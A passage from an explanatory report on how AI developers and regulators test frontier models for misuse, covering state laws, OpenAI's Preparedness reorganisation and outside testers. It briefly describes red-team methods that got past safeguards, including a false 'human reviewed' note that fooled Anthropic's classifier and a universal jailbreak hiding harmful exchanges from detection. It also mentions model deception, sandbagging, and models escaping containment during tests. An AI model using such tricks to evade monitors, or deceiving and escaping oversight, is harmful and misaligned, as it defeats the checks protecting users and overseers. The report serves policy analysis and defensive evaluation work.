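Only the first plainly describes a person misusing a model. If a criminal closely directed a model to carry out a billion-dollar hack, the incident might fall outside the definition because a human was supervising the model. The definition also excludes risk from information people can easily find elsewhere.

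A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or "substantially modified" model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company could presumably report that none did. A system card counts as a transparency report if it contains the required information, so companies that already publish detailed cards may have little to add. Smaller frontier developers only have to give basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and the kinds of output the model can produce.

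Models that only employees use don't need a transparency report. Large developers must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A model could go from first internal use to public launch between two summaries. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. They recommend a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

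An earlier version of the bill would also have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text, *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), copies most of California's definitions and duties, often word for word. Unlike California's law, it specifies that large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks.

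New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme, and charges large developers for the office's costs. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Under the act, the statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts, and doesn't have to include test results.

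Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as the third state law built on the same template. The law's main addition to that template is an annual audit by an independent third party. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 and applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on auditors' access and on publishing audit results.

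The Illinois audits address a weakness in the other two state laws. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its own framework. But an Illinois auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, so a company can pass by making modest promises and keeping them. If Wren's maker never promised to test for stalking, the auditor would have no reason to report the lack of a test. The audit is also annual, so it may take place months after a model goes on sale.

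### Voluntary federal arrangements

The federal government has relied on agreement with the companies. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). If the companies appoint their auditors promptly, outside auditing could start more than a year before Illinois requires it. But the accord is voluntary, so a company faces no legal penalty under it for delaying the appointment or limiting what its auditor may see.

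### A photo-editing feature under each set of rules

Suppose Wren's maker now wants to let users edit any photograph on a web page by typing an instruction. Wren's underlying language model has been on the market for months, the company qualifies as a large frontier developer, and the New York and Illinois laws are in force. A student could ask Wren to undress a classmate in a school photo. People have made similar images with xAI's Grok, so this misuse is foreseeable.

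Like OpenAI's governance framework, the EU Code treats a new tool or integration as a possible reason to update the risk report. A maker that has deliberately changed its model must complete a full new assessment before launch if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the change materially undermines its case for accepting the model's risks. For example, a tool that generates fake photographs could make an influence campaign more convincing, so the maker should at least reconsider the risk of harmful manipulation. If it concludes that its earlier reasoning still holds, it can launch the tool without a new assessment.

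It is less clear whether the Code requires a test for the fake nude itself. The Code includes non-consensual intimate images among the examples that companies must draw on when they list possible risks. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The maker could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced models because much weaker image tools can already undress people in photographs. The AI Office might disagree, but if the argument succeeds, this part of the Code doesn't require a test for such images.

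California's requirements depend mainly on whether the feature creates a "substantially modified version" of the model. A company that retrains its language model to produce images has probably created one, while a company that connects the unchanged model to a separate image generator can more easily say it hasn't. The law lets each company describe in its framework how it decides.

The maker must publish a new transparency report by launch, but only if the answer is yes. The report would have to list images as a kind of output and summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk. It wouldn't have to mention fake nudes, because they don't meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

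The result in New York would be the same, and the disclosure statement wouldn't change, since the company's owners and contacts are the same. Illinois also requires reports on substantially modified models. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, an earlier text of the bill, refers to how the developer determines that a model has changed enough to qualify. From 2028, an auditor could check whether the developer had applied its own definition consistently. The White House accord creates no legal duty to test the feature.

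The company could still test the feature voluntarily, as Microsoft's red team does with individual applications. Other laws may ban the images or punish the student who makes them, but they don't necessarily require the company to look for the problem before launch.

### Enforcement

New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws before 1 January 2027. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation and allow up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of that revenue, and for the largest developers the share is far smaller. In California and New York, the penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller ones also have to publish basic reports.

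California and New York prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but both exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An Attorney General would therefore need evidence of what the company knew. Employees who assess these risks could provide some of it, because California protects them if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law.

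The AI Office can see more than the states can because it receives the full model reports and can ask for further documents, but it may not have enough people to examine them. When the Commission published the Code in 2025, the experts who had led the drafting recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and wrote that following developments at the frontier was "nobody's job" there.

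Regulators also learn about failures from incident reports, but the rules differ on what counts as an incident. In one case, criminals used Anthropic's models to steal data from a software provider's customers. Under the EU Code, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, but this theft probably wouldn't qualify in either state, because nobody was hurt and the losses were presumably below $1 billion.

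California will publish a yearly summary of the incidents its officials have reviewed, starting in 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. Both states will anonymise the summaries, so they won't show which company's model was involved.

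## How the internal teams are organised and staffed

Laws and safety frameworks mostly let developers decide which staff assess a product for misuse. The large developers divide the work among several teams. Outsiders know the names of some of these teams but rarely how many people work in them. OpenAI's teams are the best documented publicly, partly because the press has covered each reorganisation.

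### Six kinds of work

Launching a product like Wren, the hypothetical browser assistant, takes at least six kinds of work. A small company might give several of them to one person.

- Severe-risk threat modellers work out how somebody could use a model to cause mass harm. They would study the model under Wren and might never look at Wren.
- Product policy staff write the rules for customers, such as a ban on tracking people without their consent. They also decide borderline cases, such as a woman who wants to find a lost school friend.
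- Safeguards engineers turn the rules into trained refusals, filters and limits on what the product can do.
- Security red teamers attack the product as a hacker would, for example with prompt injection.
- Abuse investigators look for customers who break the rules after launch, and work out how they did it.
- Launch reviewers check the evidence from everyone else before the product goes out.

The case of the man who wants to find his former partner would fall mostly to the policy staff before launch and to the investigators afterwards. The work can easily fail when it passes from one team to another. For example, if the policy staff ban tracking but never tell the engineers what a tracking request looks like, Wren will have no way to enforce the ban.

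### Which teams the companies have named

For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to name the teams that work mainly on technical safety research, describe their focus and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff. The table combines their answers with what Microsoft has published about its red team.

| Company | Teams named | Misuse work they appear to do | Technical staff reported |
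|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness, dangerous capability evaluations, safety oversight and control, and others | Severe-risk threat models, capability tests, safeguards | No number |
| Anthropic | Frontier red team, safeguards, alignment science, interpretability | Capability tests, policy tests, filters, action against abusive accounts | No number |
| Meta | A combined preparedness, red teaming and alignment team; an AI security team | Severe-risk assessment and red teaming, judging by the names | No number |
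| Z.ai | Safety Center | Jailbreak prevention, classifiers, live safety controls | "10+" |
| Google DeepMind | None in its published survey answers | Severe-risk tests, by a team the answers don't name | No number |
| Microsoft | AI red team | Attacks on models and finished applications | Not in the index |
| xAI | None; it didn't return the survey | Capability tests, by a team it hasn't named to the institute | No number |

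A company that doesn't name a team may still have one, and may not be keeping it secret. Google DeepMind, for example, publishes detailed tests for severe risks, so it must have people who design them. The survey also asked only about technical research, which leaves out most policy staff and abuse investigators. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently employ investigators, since both publish reports on accounts they have banned, but neither company gave a number in its answer.

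The answers are also hard to compare. OpenAI listed "subteams and projects", so some entries may be temporary. Several, such as the work on scheming, concern a model's own behaviour and have little to do with misuse by customers. Meta named one team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, which could mean that the same people do all three or that three groups share a manager. Anthropic's post *Building safeguards for Claude* is more informative because it describes a team that works on policy, enforcement and engineering together, so the people who write a rule belong to the same organisation as the people who build the filter.

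Launch review is even less clear from outside. OpenAI has an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, for this review. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment independently of the executives.

### The few published headcounts

Only Z.ai gave a headcount in the survey. It reported at least ten technical staff at its Safety Center and described their work as immediate product safety rather than longer-term research. The figure is from June 2026 or earlier.

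Ten people would be a small team for a company that trains its own frontier models, especially as Z.ai also told the institute that it had a round-the-clock duty roster for emergencies. Keeping one person at a desk at all times takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. That would be about 40% of a ten-person team if the Safety Center staffed the post alone. Z.ai more likely shares the duty with other departments or has staff on call at home, but then fewer safety specialists are available when something goes wrong at night.

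The institute's summary reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. Because xAI didn't answer the survey, this doesn't establish that it has no safety team. xAI reports test scores without risk levels, which is roughly what one would expect from a company with people to run tests but too few to interpret them.

Nobody can therefore rank the large developers by the number of people they employ to prevent misuse. Even complete headcounts might not be comparable, because one company could count the engineers who maintain its spam filter as safety staff while another counts engineers doing the same work as product staff.

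### What OpenAI wants from a threat modeller

OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* in San Francisco offers $325,000 a year plus equity, according to a copy from 17 July 2026. The person hired will "own" the company's whole approach to identifying, modelling and forecasting severe risks from its most advanced systems.

The job covers every area of misuse that the Preparedness team handles, such as biology, cyberattacks and attack planning, as well as loss of control and AI systems that speed up their own development. The threat modeller has to keep a written model of each danger up to date and check that the company's capability evaluations test for it. For example, if the biology threat model lists inability to troubleshoot an experiment as the main reason novices fail, and the tests cover only published facts, the threat modeller should notice the gap and have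 it fixed.

Later in the process, the threat modeller works with the heads of biology and cyber to estimate how much risk will remain once the planned safeguards are in place. The threat modeller also has to explain to colleagues when and why an expensive safeguard is necessary. This is probably harder than it sounds, because an engineer who has to delay a launch by a month will want a better reason than a general worry about pandemics. With a good threat model, the threat modeller can show which step of an attack the safeguard would block.

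OpenAI looks for long experience in threat modelling, risk analysis or adversarial thinking, for instance in computer security, national security or safety. Candidates should also know the research on AI alignment, understand how evaluations work and be able to explain complicated risks to people without technical training. The advertisement doesn't require a degree in biology or any other subject, which makes sense if the subject leads supply the specialist knowledge.

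The job listing doesn't mention experience with stalking, fraud or domestic abuse. OpenAI's Preparedness team deals with threats that "could scale to an extreme level of severity", so "all misuse areas" means all areas of extreme misuse. A former intelligence analyst might be excellent at this job and still know little about how a violent ex-husband finds his former wife's address. OpenAI may employ other people who know a great deal about that.

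According to the advertisement, OpenAI wanted one person in mid-July to connect the separate subjects, and it described that person as the "central node" between technical, governance and policy staff. The advertisement doesn't show whether OpenAI hired anyone. A public dispute followed over whether anyone still had the role a month later.

### Four changes at the top of Preparedness

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in October 2023 under Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor. In July 2024 it moved him to research on AI reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over. By April 2025 Candela had left the post and become what he described as an intern on a team that works on healthcare uses of AI. A spokesperson said Candela had been closely involved in the new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. The company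 had also recently restructured its safety organisation and put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI then seems to have gone about ten months without a publicly named head of Preparedness. In December 2025 it advertised the post at $555,000 a year plus equity, about 1.7 times the salary it later offered the threat modeller. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the post, which he held for about five months.

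None of the three heads stayed for a year. A threat model depends on judgements that people don't always write down, such as why a team dismissed a certain scenario, so a new head has to reconstruct those judgements or make them again. Each change may still have had a good reason, and specialists in a young field get many offers. The salary suggests that OpenAI considered the post important in December 2025, but it doesn't show how much authority the post carried.

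### Safety joins research in July 2026

Preparedness was part of Safety Systems, which Johannes Heidecke had led since 2024. When OpenAI answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, it named two leaders, Heidecke and Mia Glaese, who led alignment. The institute published that answer in July, but it went out of date the same month.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, summarised a Wired report that Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent replacement. According to Stan, it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety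 organisation under a research leader.

Jackson Chen (2026) summarised the story slightly differently for Engadget in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, writing that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace Heidecke's role. The two accounts are compatible if Glaese took over the wider responsibility and Jain the daily management.

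The merger put one executive in charge of both making models more capable and finding out whether they are dangerous. She can give safety staff earlier access to a new model and order a change to its training without negotiating with another department. But if research is behind schedule and a safety team wants three more weeks for tests, she has to choose between two of her own responsibilities.

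### Whether OpenAI disbanded the team

In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. The paper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over the separate subjects, including biology and cyber. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the claim and concluded that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. It added that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Scandinaro had stayed at the company to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

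OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets, and said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The spokesperson called her "our head of safety" and did not use the word "interim".

Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) is a corrected version of a story that had repeated the Financial Times's claim. Engadget apologised for the inaccuracy and said it understood that the only change to the team was Scandinaro's departure as its head. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same statement from the company. The Next Web left its original article unchanged, added OpenAI's denial above it, and admitted that it should have asked the company for comment before publishing.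 It also noted on 18 August that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

The two sides disagree about less than the headlines suggest. In both accounts, a senior person is in charge of each subject and Scandinaro is not in charge of them all. The dispute is over whether the remaining people still form a team. OpenAI could keep Preparedness on its organisation chart while the subject leads work almost entirely apart, or it could remove the head and change little else, with the leads still meeting, sharing staff and working from the same threat models.

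The July advertisement slightly weakens the claim of a break-up, because it already refers to "Bio and Cyber Leads", so separate subject leads were not new in August. But in the same advertisement OpenAI wanted the threat modeller to connect the subjects, and a team organised only by subject would lack that connection.

The three subjects in the statement are the ones OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, so they leave out harmful manipulation. Someone else may be responsible for it. If nobody is, the omission would illustrate a problem with dividing the work among subject leads, because nobody requests staff or tests for a risk without a lead.

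OpenAI made its denial on the record and knows the facts, but it also has an interest in how they look before its planned public share sale. Most readers got the Financial Times's account through other outlets, at least two of which changed or qualified their stories. This evidence is enough to conclude that the team lost its leader and that its subject leads report to Jain, but not that OpenAI abolished the team.

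### What has changed since August

OpenAI has since strengthened oversight at board level. In September, Paul Christiano, who led the company's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*. When he joined, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. His appointment doesn't fill the gap that Scandinaro left, because a board member can question the staff's work but can't do it for them.

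In November OpenAI described a longer series of internal checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages for a model, which are research, use by employees and release. Staff must complete a safety review before a model can advance. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the conclusions, and the board committee oversees them. This probably gives the safety teams more work than a single review before launch would. OpenAI has automated part of the work by having its strongest models try to break out of the systems that contain models during training.

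OpenAI also has a "frontier assurances lead", Lama Ahmad, who spoke for the company in November about a programme that gives outside assessors access to internal tools, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

The same month, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and related incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that put growth and fast development before safety, and says the company failed to follow its own internal policies. No court has tested these allegations, and they concern models that escaped during tests more than misuse by customers. If proven, they would suggest that OpenAI's main problem was how managers handled safety rules, which reorganising teams would not fix by itself.

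These developments don't settle whether Preparedness has a new head, or whether anyone became the threat modeller.

### A central team or staff in product teams

The August dispute attracted attention because it raised the old question in security work of whether a company should keep its risk specialists together in one team or place them in the teams that build the products.

One reason to have a central team is that some dangers involve more than one subject. A group might use a model's hacking skills to steal data from a laboratory and its knowledge of biology to interpret the data. A cyber lead might rate the theft as minor because the laboratory is small, and a biology lead might assume that outsiders can't get the data. Someone who reads both threat models is more likely to notice the combined danger.

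A central team can also apply what it learns from each product to the others. If its testers discover that users can defeat a video app's filter by splitting a request into harmless-looking steps, they can try the same trick on Wren the next day. A specialist who works only on Wren may have to discover the trick independently or wait for a customer to find it.

The Next Web emphasises accountability. When one named team judges that a model is dangerous, regulators, reporters and the company's own staff know whom to question afterwards. It is harder to question a judgement that several senior people made in separate teams, particularly if the company doesn't name them.

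The main argument for placing specialists in product teams is that they know the product. An engineer who works on Wren knows that it can read any account the user has left open. A central weapons specialist might test the model for a week without learning this. The engineer can also fix a problem quickly, perhaps by stopping Wren from combining a person's posts with a map, while a central team would have to write a report and persuade someone to act on it. The Next Web argues more bluntly that a central team can become a place where a company files warnings without acting on them.

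Microsoft has a central red team that finds problems and product teams that fix them, which somewhat shields the testers from pressure to meet the launch date. Alibaba also divides the work, between the team that makes its Qwen models and the company's security team, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Independence is the weakest argument for central teams, at least as companies have built them so far. Their members work for the same company as the product staff and often own shares in it. At OpenAI, the subject leads report to Jain, and since July the safety teams have reported to an executive who also runs research. A central team is still somewhat more independent than a specialist in a product team, who is under more direct pressure because they may sit next to the colleague whose launch they delay.

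OpenAI's recent record doesn't show that either arrangement works better. The attack on Hugging Face happened while Preparedness still had its own head, so having a central team didn't prevent it. That may be weak evidence about the team, since other staff could have been responsible for securing the test environment. In early August, after the alleged break-up, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities. Some part of the company could evidently still slow development, but OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision.

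Whether misuse specialists should work in a central team or in product teams probably depends on the harm. Few people understand how a novice might make a pathogen, and an error could be catastrophic, so it makes sense to keep those specialists together and let them see every model. A company that has only product specialists may never assemble the evidence of a severe risk. Stalking, fraud and fake nudes depend heavily on what each product can do, and the safeguards against them need frequent small fixes. A central team alone will tend to miss these more ordinary crimes. A specialist in the product team will handle them better, provided that somebody outside that team sees the results before launch.

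### A staffing plan for one launch

Suppose Wren's maker has ten weeks before launch and wants to test properly for stalking and other common misuse. The hours in this plan are invented. The last column shows whether OpenAI's Threat Modeler job post includes each task. Companies may well advertise other jobs that include the tasks marked "no".

| Task | Staff | Person-weeks | Part of the Threat Modeler post? |
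|---|---|---|---|
| Write threat models for stalking, fraud and similar misuse | 1 analyst for 3 weeks | 3 | The same skills, but for extreme harms |
| Write the rules and decide borderline cases | 1 policy specialist for 2 weeks | 2 | No |
| Attack Wren, grade the results and test again after repairs | 5 testers for 2 weeks | 10 | Partly: checks that tests match the risks |
| Build refusals, filters and product changes | 2 engineers for 4 weeks | 8 | Partly: helps turn threat models into safeguard designs |
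| Test whether a malicious web page can hijack Wren | 1 security tester for 3 weeks | 3 | No |
| Prepare to detect abusive accounts and receive victims' complaints | 1 investigator for 2 weeks | 2 | No |
| Review the evidence from outside the product team | 2 reviewers for 1 week | 2 | Partly: explains why safeguards are needed |

The plan takes 30 person-weeks. At the threat modeller's salary of $6,250 a week, the work would cost $187,500 before equity, benefits and overheads, which a frontier developer can afford. The wage cost may be lower, because most of these people would probably earn less than the threat modeller.

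Time is the tighter limit. The analyst needs the first three weeks to produce a threat model, because the testers can't choose sensible attacks without one. The testers then spend one week attacking Wren, the engineers spend four on repairs, the testers spend another week on new attacks, and the reviewers take the last week. The other tasks can run alongside. This fills all ten weeks. If the company brings the launch forward by two weeks, the easiest things to drop are the second round of attacks and the review, but it would then ship the repairs without knowing whether they work.

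The plan also gives a rough idea of how many launches a team could cover. Ten people who each work 46 weeks a year have 460 person-weeks, enough for about 15 launches like Wren's. A company that shipped a new product or feature every week would need 34 people to test each one as thoroughly. It could instead reserve the full plan for five major launches and spend three person-weeks on each smaller change, mainly to check whether the old threat model still applies. Ten people could then cover the five major launches and about 100 smaller changes a year. Someone would have to decide which changes counted as small, and letting Wren repeat a search every morning might look small.

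## Outside testers and contractors

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all use outside testers as well as their own staff to test their flagship models before release. Outsiders can bring knowledge that the company lacks, and they usually have less to lose from a delayed launch. But they mostly look for severe risks such as weapons and hacking. The developer also generally chooses the testers, decides what they can see and has a say in what they publish.

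### What each group supplies

Government institutes supply expertise in national security. The main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives examples of weaknesses that government testers found by attacking the company's classifiers. An attacker could get past an early version by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the text. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the usual detection methods, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguard instead of only blocking that attack. This is Anthropic's own account, but a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its safeguards.

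Specialist evaluators are small organisations, mostly non-profits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Each tends to develop its own tests for a few subjects, such as biology at SecureBio and hacking at Irregular. Apollo Research looks for deception by models, while METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what models can do on their own and whether they behave as intended.

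Individual experts know how a crime or a laboratory procedure works in practice. Contract workers can write large numbers of harmful prompts and grade the answers.

The maker of Wren, the hypothetical browser assistant, would mainly need individual experts and contract workers. A counsellor who has helped stalking victims could explain how stalkers find people, and contract workers could then test Wren with hundreds of variations on those methods. An institute that focuses on pathogens and cyberattacks would probably turn the job down.

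### How OpenAI recruits and uses experts

OpenAI draws on its Red Teaming Network. OpenAI (2025) describes the members as individual specialists, research institutions and civil society organisations that look for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as harms to society.

In its 2025 paper on external red teaming, the company describes a four-step method. Staff choose testers to suit the questions they want answered, and decide which versions of the model the testers will get. They provide instructions and an interface for recording results. Afterwards, they turn the findings into tests they can rerun on later models.

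Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. They tested successive versions of the model over several months, according to the company's report in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The range of languages is useful because safeguards that work in English may fail in others.

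OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red teaming from expert probing, in which specialists assess a model's capabilities rather than attack its safeguards. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of specialists tested its own biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to answer any request. They then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

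This method tests the model on more realistic work than exam questions do. But an expert may misjudge where a beginner would get stuck. An expert who had read only the models' answers in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues might have expected more novices to succeed than did.

OpenAI also asks outsiders to review tests it runs itself. Before it released the open-weight gpt-oss models, the company trained them further to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. Few outside organisations have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI had outside reviewers examine its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the experiment in response, and recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. Such a review can expose a weak argument, but the reviewers still depend on the company's data.

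### Contract workers who write and grade prompts

Outsiders can learn less about contract workers than about any other group of testers. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, Meta named two companies that recruit people for this type of work. Scale AI tested whether Meta's model resisted harmful requests, and Handshake AI tested how well it withstood jailbreaks. Meta didn't say how many people took part or whether they were contractors.

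The work can be unpleasant. To test Wren properly, somebody has to write as the stalker would, read the reply, and try again with a better lie. Testing for misuse involving child abuse or suicide is much more distressing. The work is also slow. At ten minutes each, reading and grading the 400 conversations in the earlier example would take about 67 hours. AI graders can do much of this, but people will probably still have to read the conversations that went wrong.

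The 2024 essay that called the term red teaming "fuzzy" also urged researchers to study the employment terms and psychological effects of this work. It compared red teaming to content moderation, for which technology companies used large numbers of contract workers long before they understood how the material affected the people viewing it.

Companies disclose little about the pay and working conditions of the people who grade prompts. OpenAI says it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, but it doesn't give rates, and by assessors it means specialist organisations and experts, not graders. The survey's questions on external testing don't cover pay, hours or counselling, so a developer could score well on outside testing even if its graders work for low pay without any psychological support.

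### Who tested the flagship models

The Future of Life Institute asked companies which independent organisations had tested their latest flagship model for dangerous capabilities before its release. OpenAI gave the fullest answer, about GPT-5.5.

| Subject | Outside organisations |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | SecureBio (biology), US CAISI, UK AISI |
| Cyberattacks | Irregular, US CAISI, UK AISI |
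| Safeguards | US CAISI and UK AISI; Gray Swan and FAR.AI for universal jailbreaks |
| Deception by the model, including deliberately poor performance in tests | Apollo Research |
| Automated AI research and loss of control | METR had early access but did not evaluate the model directly |

OpenAI said that METR lacked the capacity to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly and had prioritized a longer joint project with the company. So even a willing developer may not get all the scrutiny it asks for, because there are few qualified evaluators.

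Google DeepMind named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It said outside tests covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but did not say who had tested what. Meta listed Scale AI and Handshake AI, as well as Apollo Research for deception and loss of control and Irregular for cybersecurity. It also worked with Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design on biological threats, including threat models and the interpretation of results. Anthropic named UK AISI for cyber tests and referred readers to its system cards for the rest. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing.

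Apollo Research appears on three of these lists, and Irregular and SecureBio on two each. Developers benefit from the experience these groups gained by testing rival models. But if one of Apollo's tests misses a problem, three companies may miss it too.

Almost none of the listed testers check for misuse in ordinary crime. Scale AI's work on harmful requests may have included such checks, and Google DeepMind's manipulation tests could be relevant to fraud. No organisation that specialises in stalking, domestic abuse or sexual imagery appears in the answers.

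The lists also concern models, not finished products. Testing a product may take more work and be less informative than testing a model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that results become more variable as testers move from a model to a whole system, and then to several AI agents working together. "It's a mess," she said. For Wren, a rough test of the whole product would still be more useful than a precise test of the model alone.

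### Access, time and limits

Outside testers often get a less restricted model than customers do. Google DeepMind gave its testers Gemini 3.1 Pro without the filters relevant to their subject. Two other companies reported that at least one tester had a helpful-only model, which is one that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. A model that has only had its filters removed may still refuse because of its training, and a tester can't always tell whether it is refusing a task or is unable to do it.

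OpenAI says it provides helpful-only models, and access to a model's written reasoning, when an evaluation requires them. By default, testers get a version intended for the public because, the company says, sensitive access requires strict security. This concern is fair because a stolen helpful-only model would help anyone who had it, even with harmful requests.

Outside testers get little time. Two companies answered the survey's question about the longest continuous access they gave a tester, and both chose "more than two weeks" rather than "more than three" or "more than five". This implies that the tester with the most time had between 10 and 15 working days. The EU's Code of Practice gives 20 working days as an example of a suitable period.

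Google DeepMind and two other companies said they let testers send more queries than ordinary customers but still capped the number. Google DeepMind set the cap to suit each tester's needs, but said the cap often depended on what was technically feasible. A cap can limit which tests are possible. For example, Anthropic's test of known jailbreaks used about 10,000 items, so a tester limited to 500 queries a day would need 20 days to run it once.

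Companies can also agree not to keep a record of the tests. Google DeepMind said it didn't log what outside testers typed or what the model answered, which protects the testers' methods. Anthropic says external evaluations by eligible testers use settings that prevent it from storing content. Such settings make it harder for a developer to train a model on private test questions, deliberately or by accident, which would spoil the test.

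UK AISI had unusually deep access to GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave it safeguard prototypes, the design of the monitoring system, the policy on biological content and the monitoring models' written reasoning. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak of the cyber safeguards. A criminal without inside knowledge would probably need longer.

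OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that outside red teamers it had hired confirmed that the final version blocked all verified serious cyber jailbreaks. AISI's finding is good evidence about an earlier version, but the institute could not test the final version properly, so the evidence for the fix comes from OpenAI and those red teamers.

### Who pays and who chooses

OpenAI pays some assessors in cash and gives others free use of its models. It says no payment depends on the results. In the survey, it listed CAISI, AISI and METR as having no financial ties to the company and no material commercial dependency on it. It listed Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio only as having no governance ties, so it presumably pays them. Google DeepMind also pays for evaluations. It says it checks each tester's independence first and that payment never depends on the conclusions.

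Money can influence even an honest evaluator. If three or four developers provide most of its income, its staff know that a harsh report could lose them the next contract. METR avoids part of this problem by refusing payment for its evaluations, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It still needs the companies' cooperation to do its work. New York plans to charge large developers for the cost of its new office. Testing could be funded in a similar way, with companies paying for the tester but not choosing it.

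The clearest conflict of interest is in Meta's list of testers, which includes Scale AI. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in June 2025 and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. The survey defined independent organisations as those without financial or governance ties to the developer, so Scale AI did not qualify. Meta could still truthfully answer that independent groups had tested its model, because it named several others.

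### What testers may publish

Google DeepMind and OpenAI told the institute that they had the final say over what their own reports include about outside tests. OpenAI said it shows evaluators its summaries beforehand so they can check the facts. Evaluators can publish freely about tests they run on the public model after release, but they need approval to publish results from before release.

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts. In one excerpt, confidential information includes all output from any model version the public can't use, and the tester's own work based on that output. On a plain reading, results from a helpful-only model would stay confidential even after launch, because the public never gets that version. Under another excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except those for trade secrets.

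Suppose Wren's maker used the same terms. A counsellor tests an early version and finds that it will tell a stalker when and where his former partner goes running. The company changes the model before launch, so the version she tested never becomes public. She would need the company's approval to warn other victims' groups about this kind of misuse, even though a rival's browser assistant might have the same fault.

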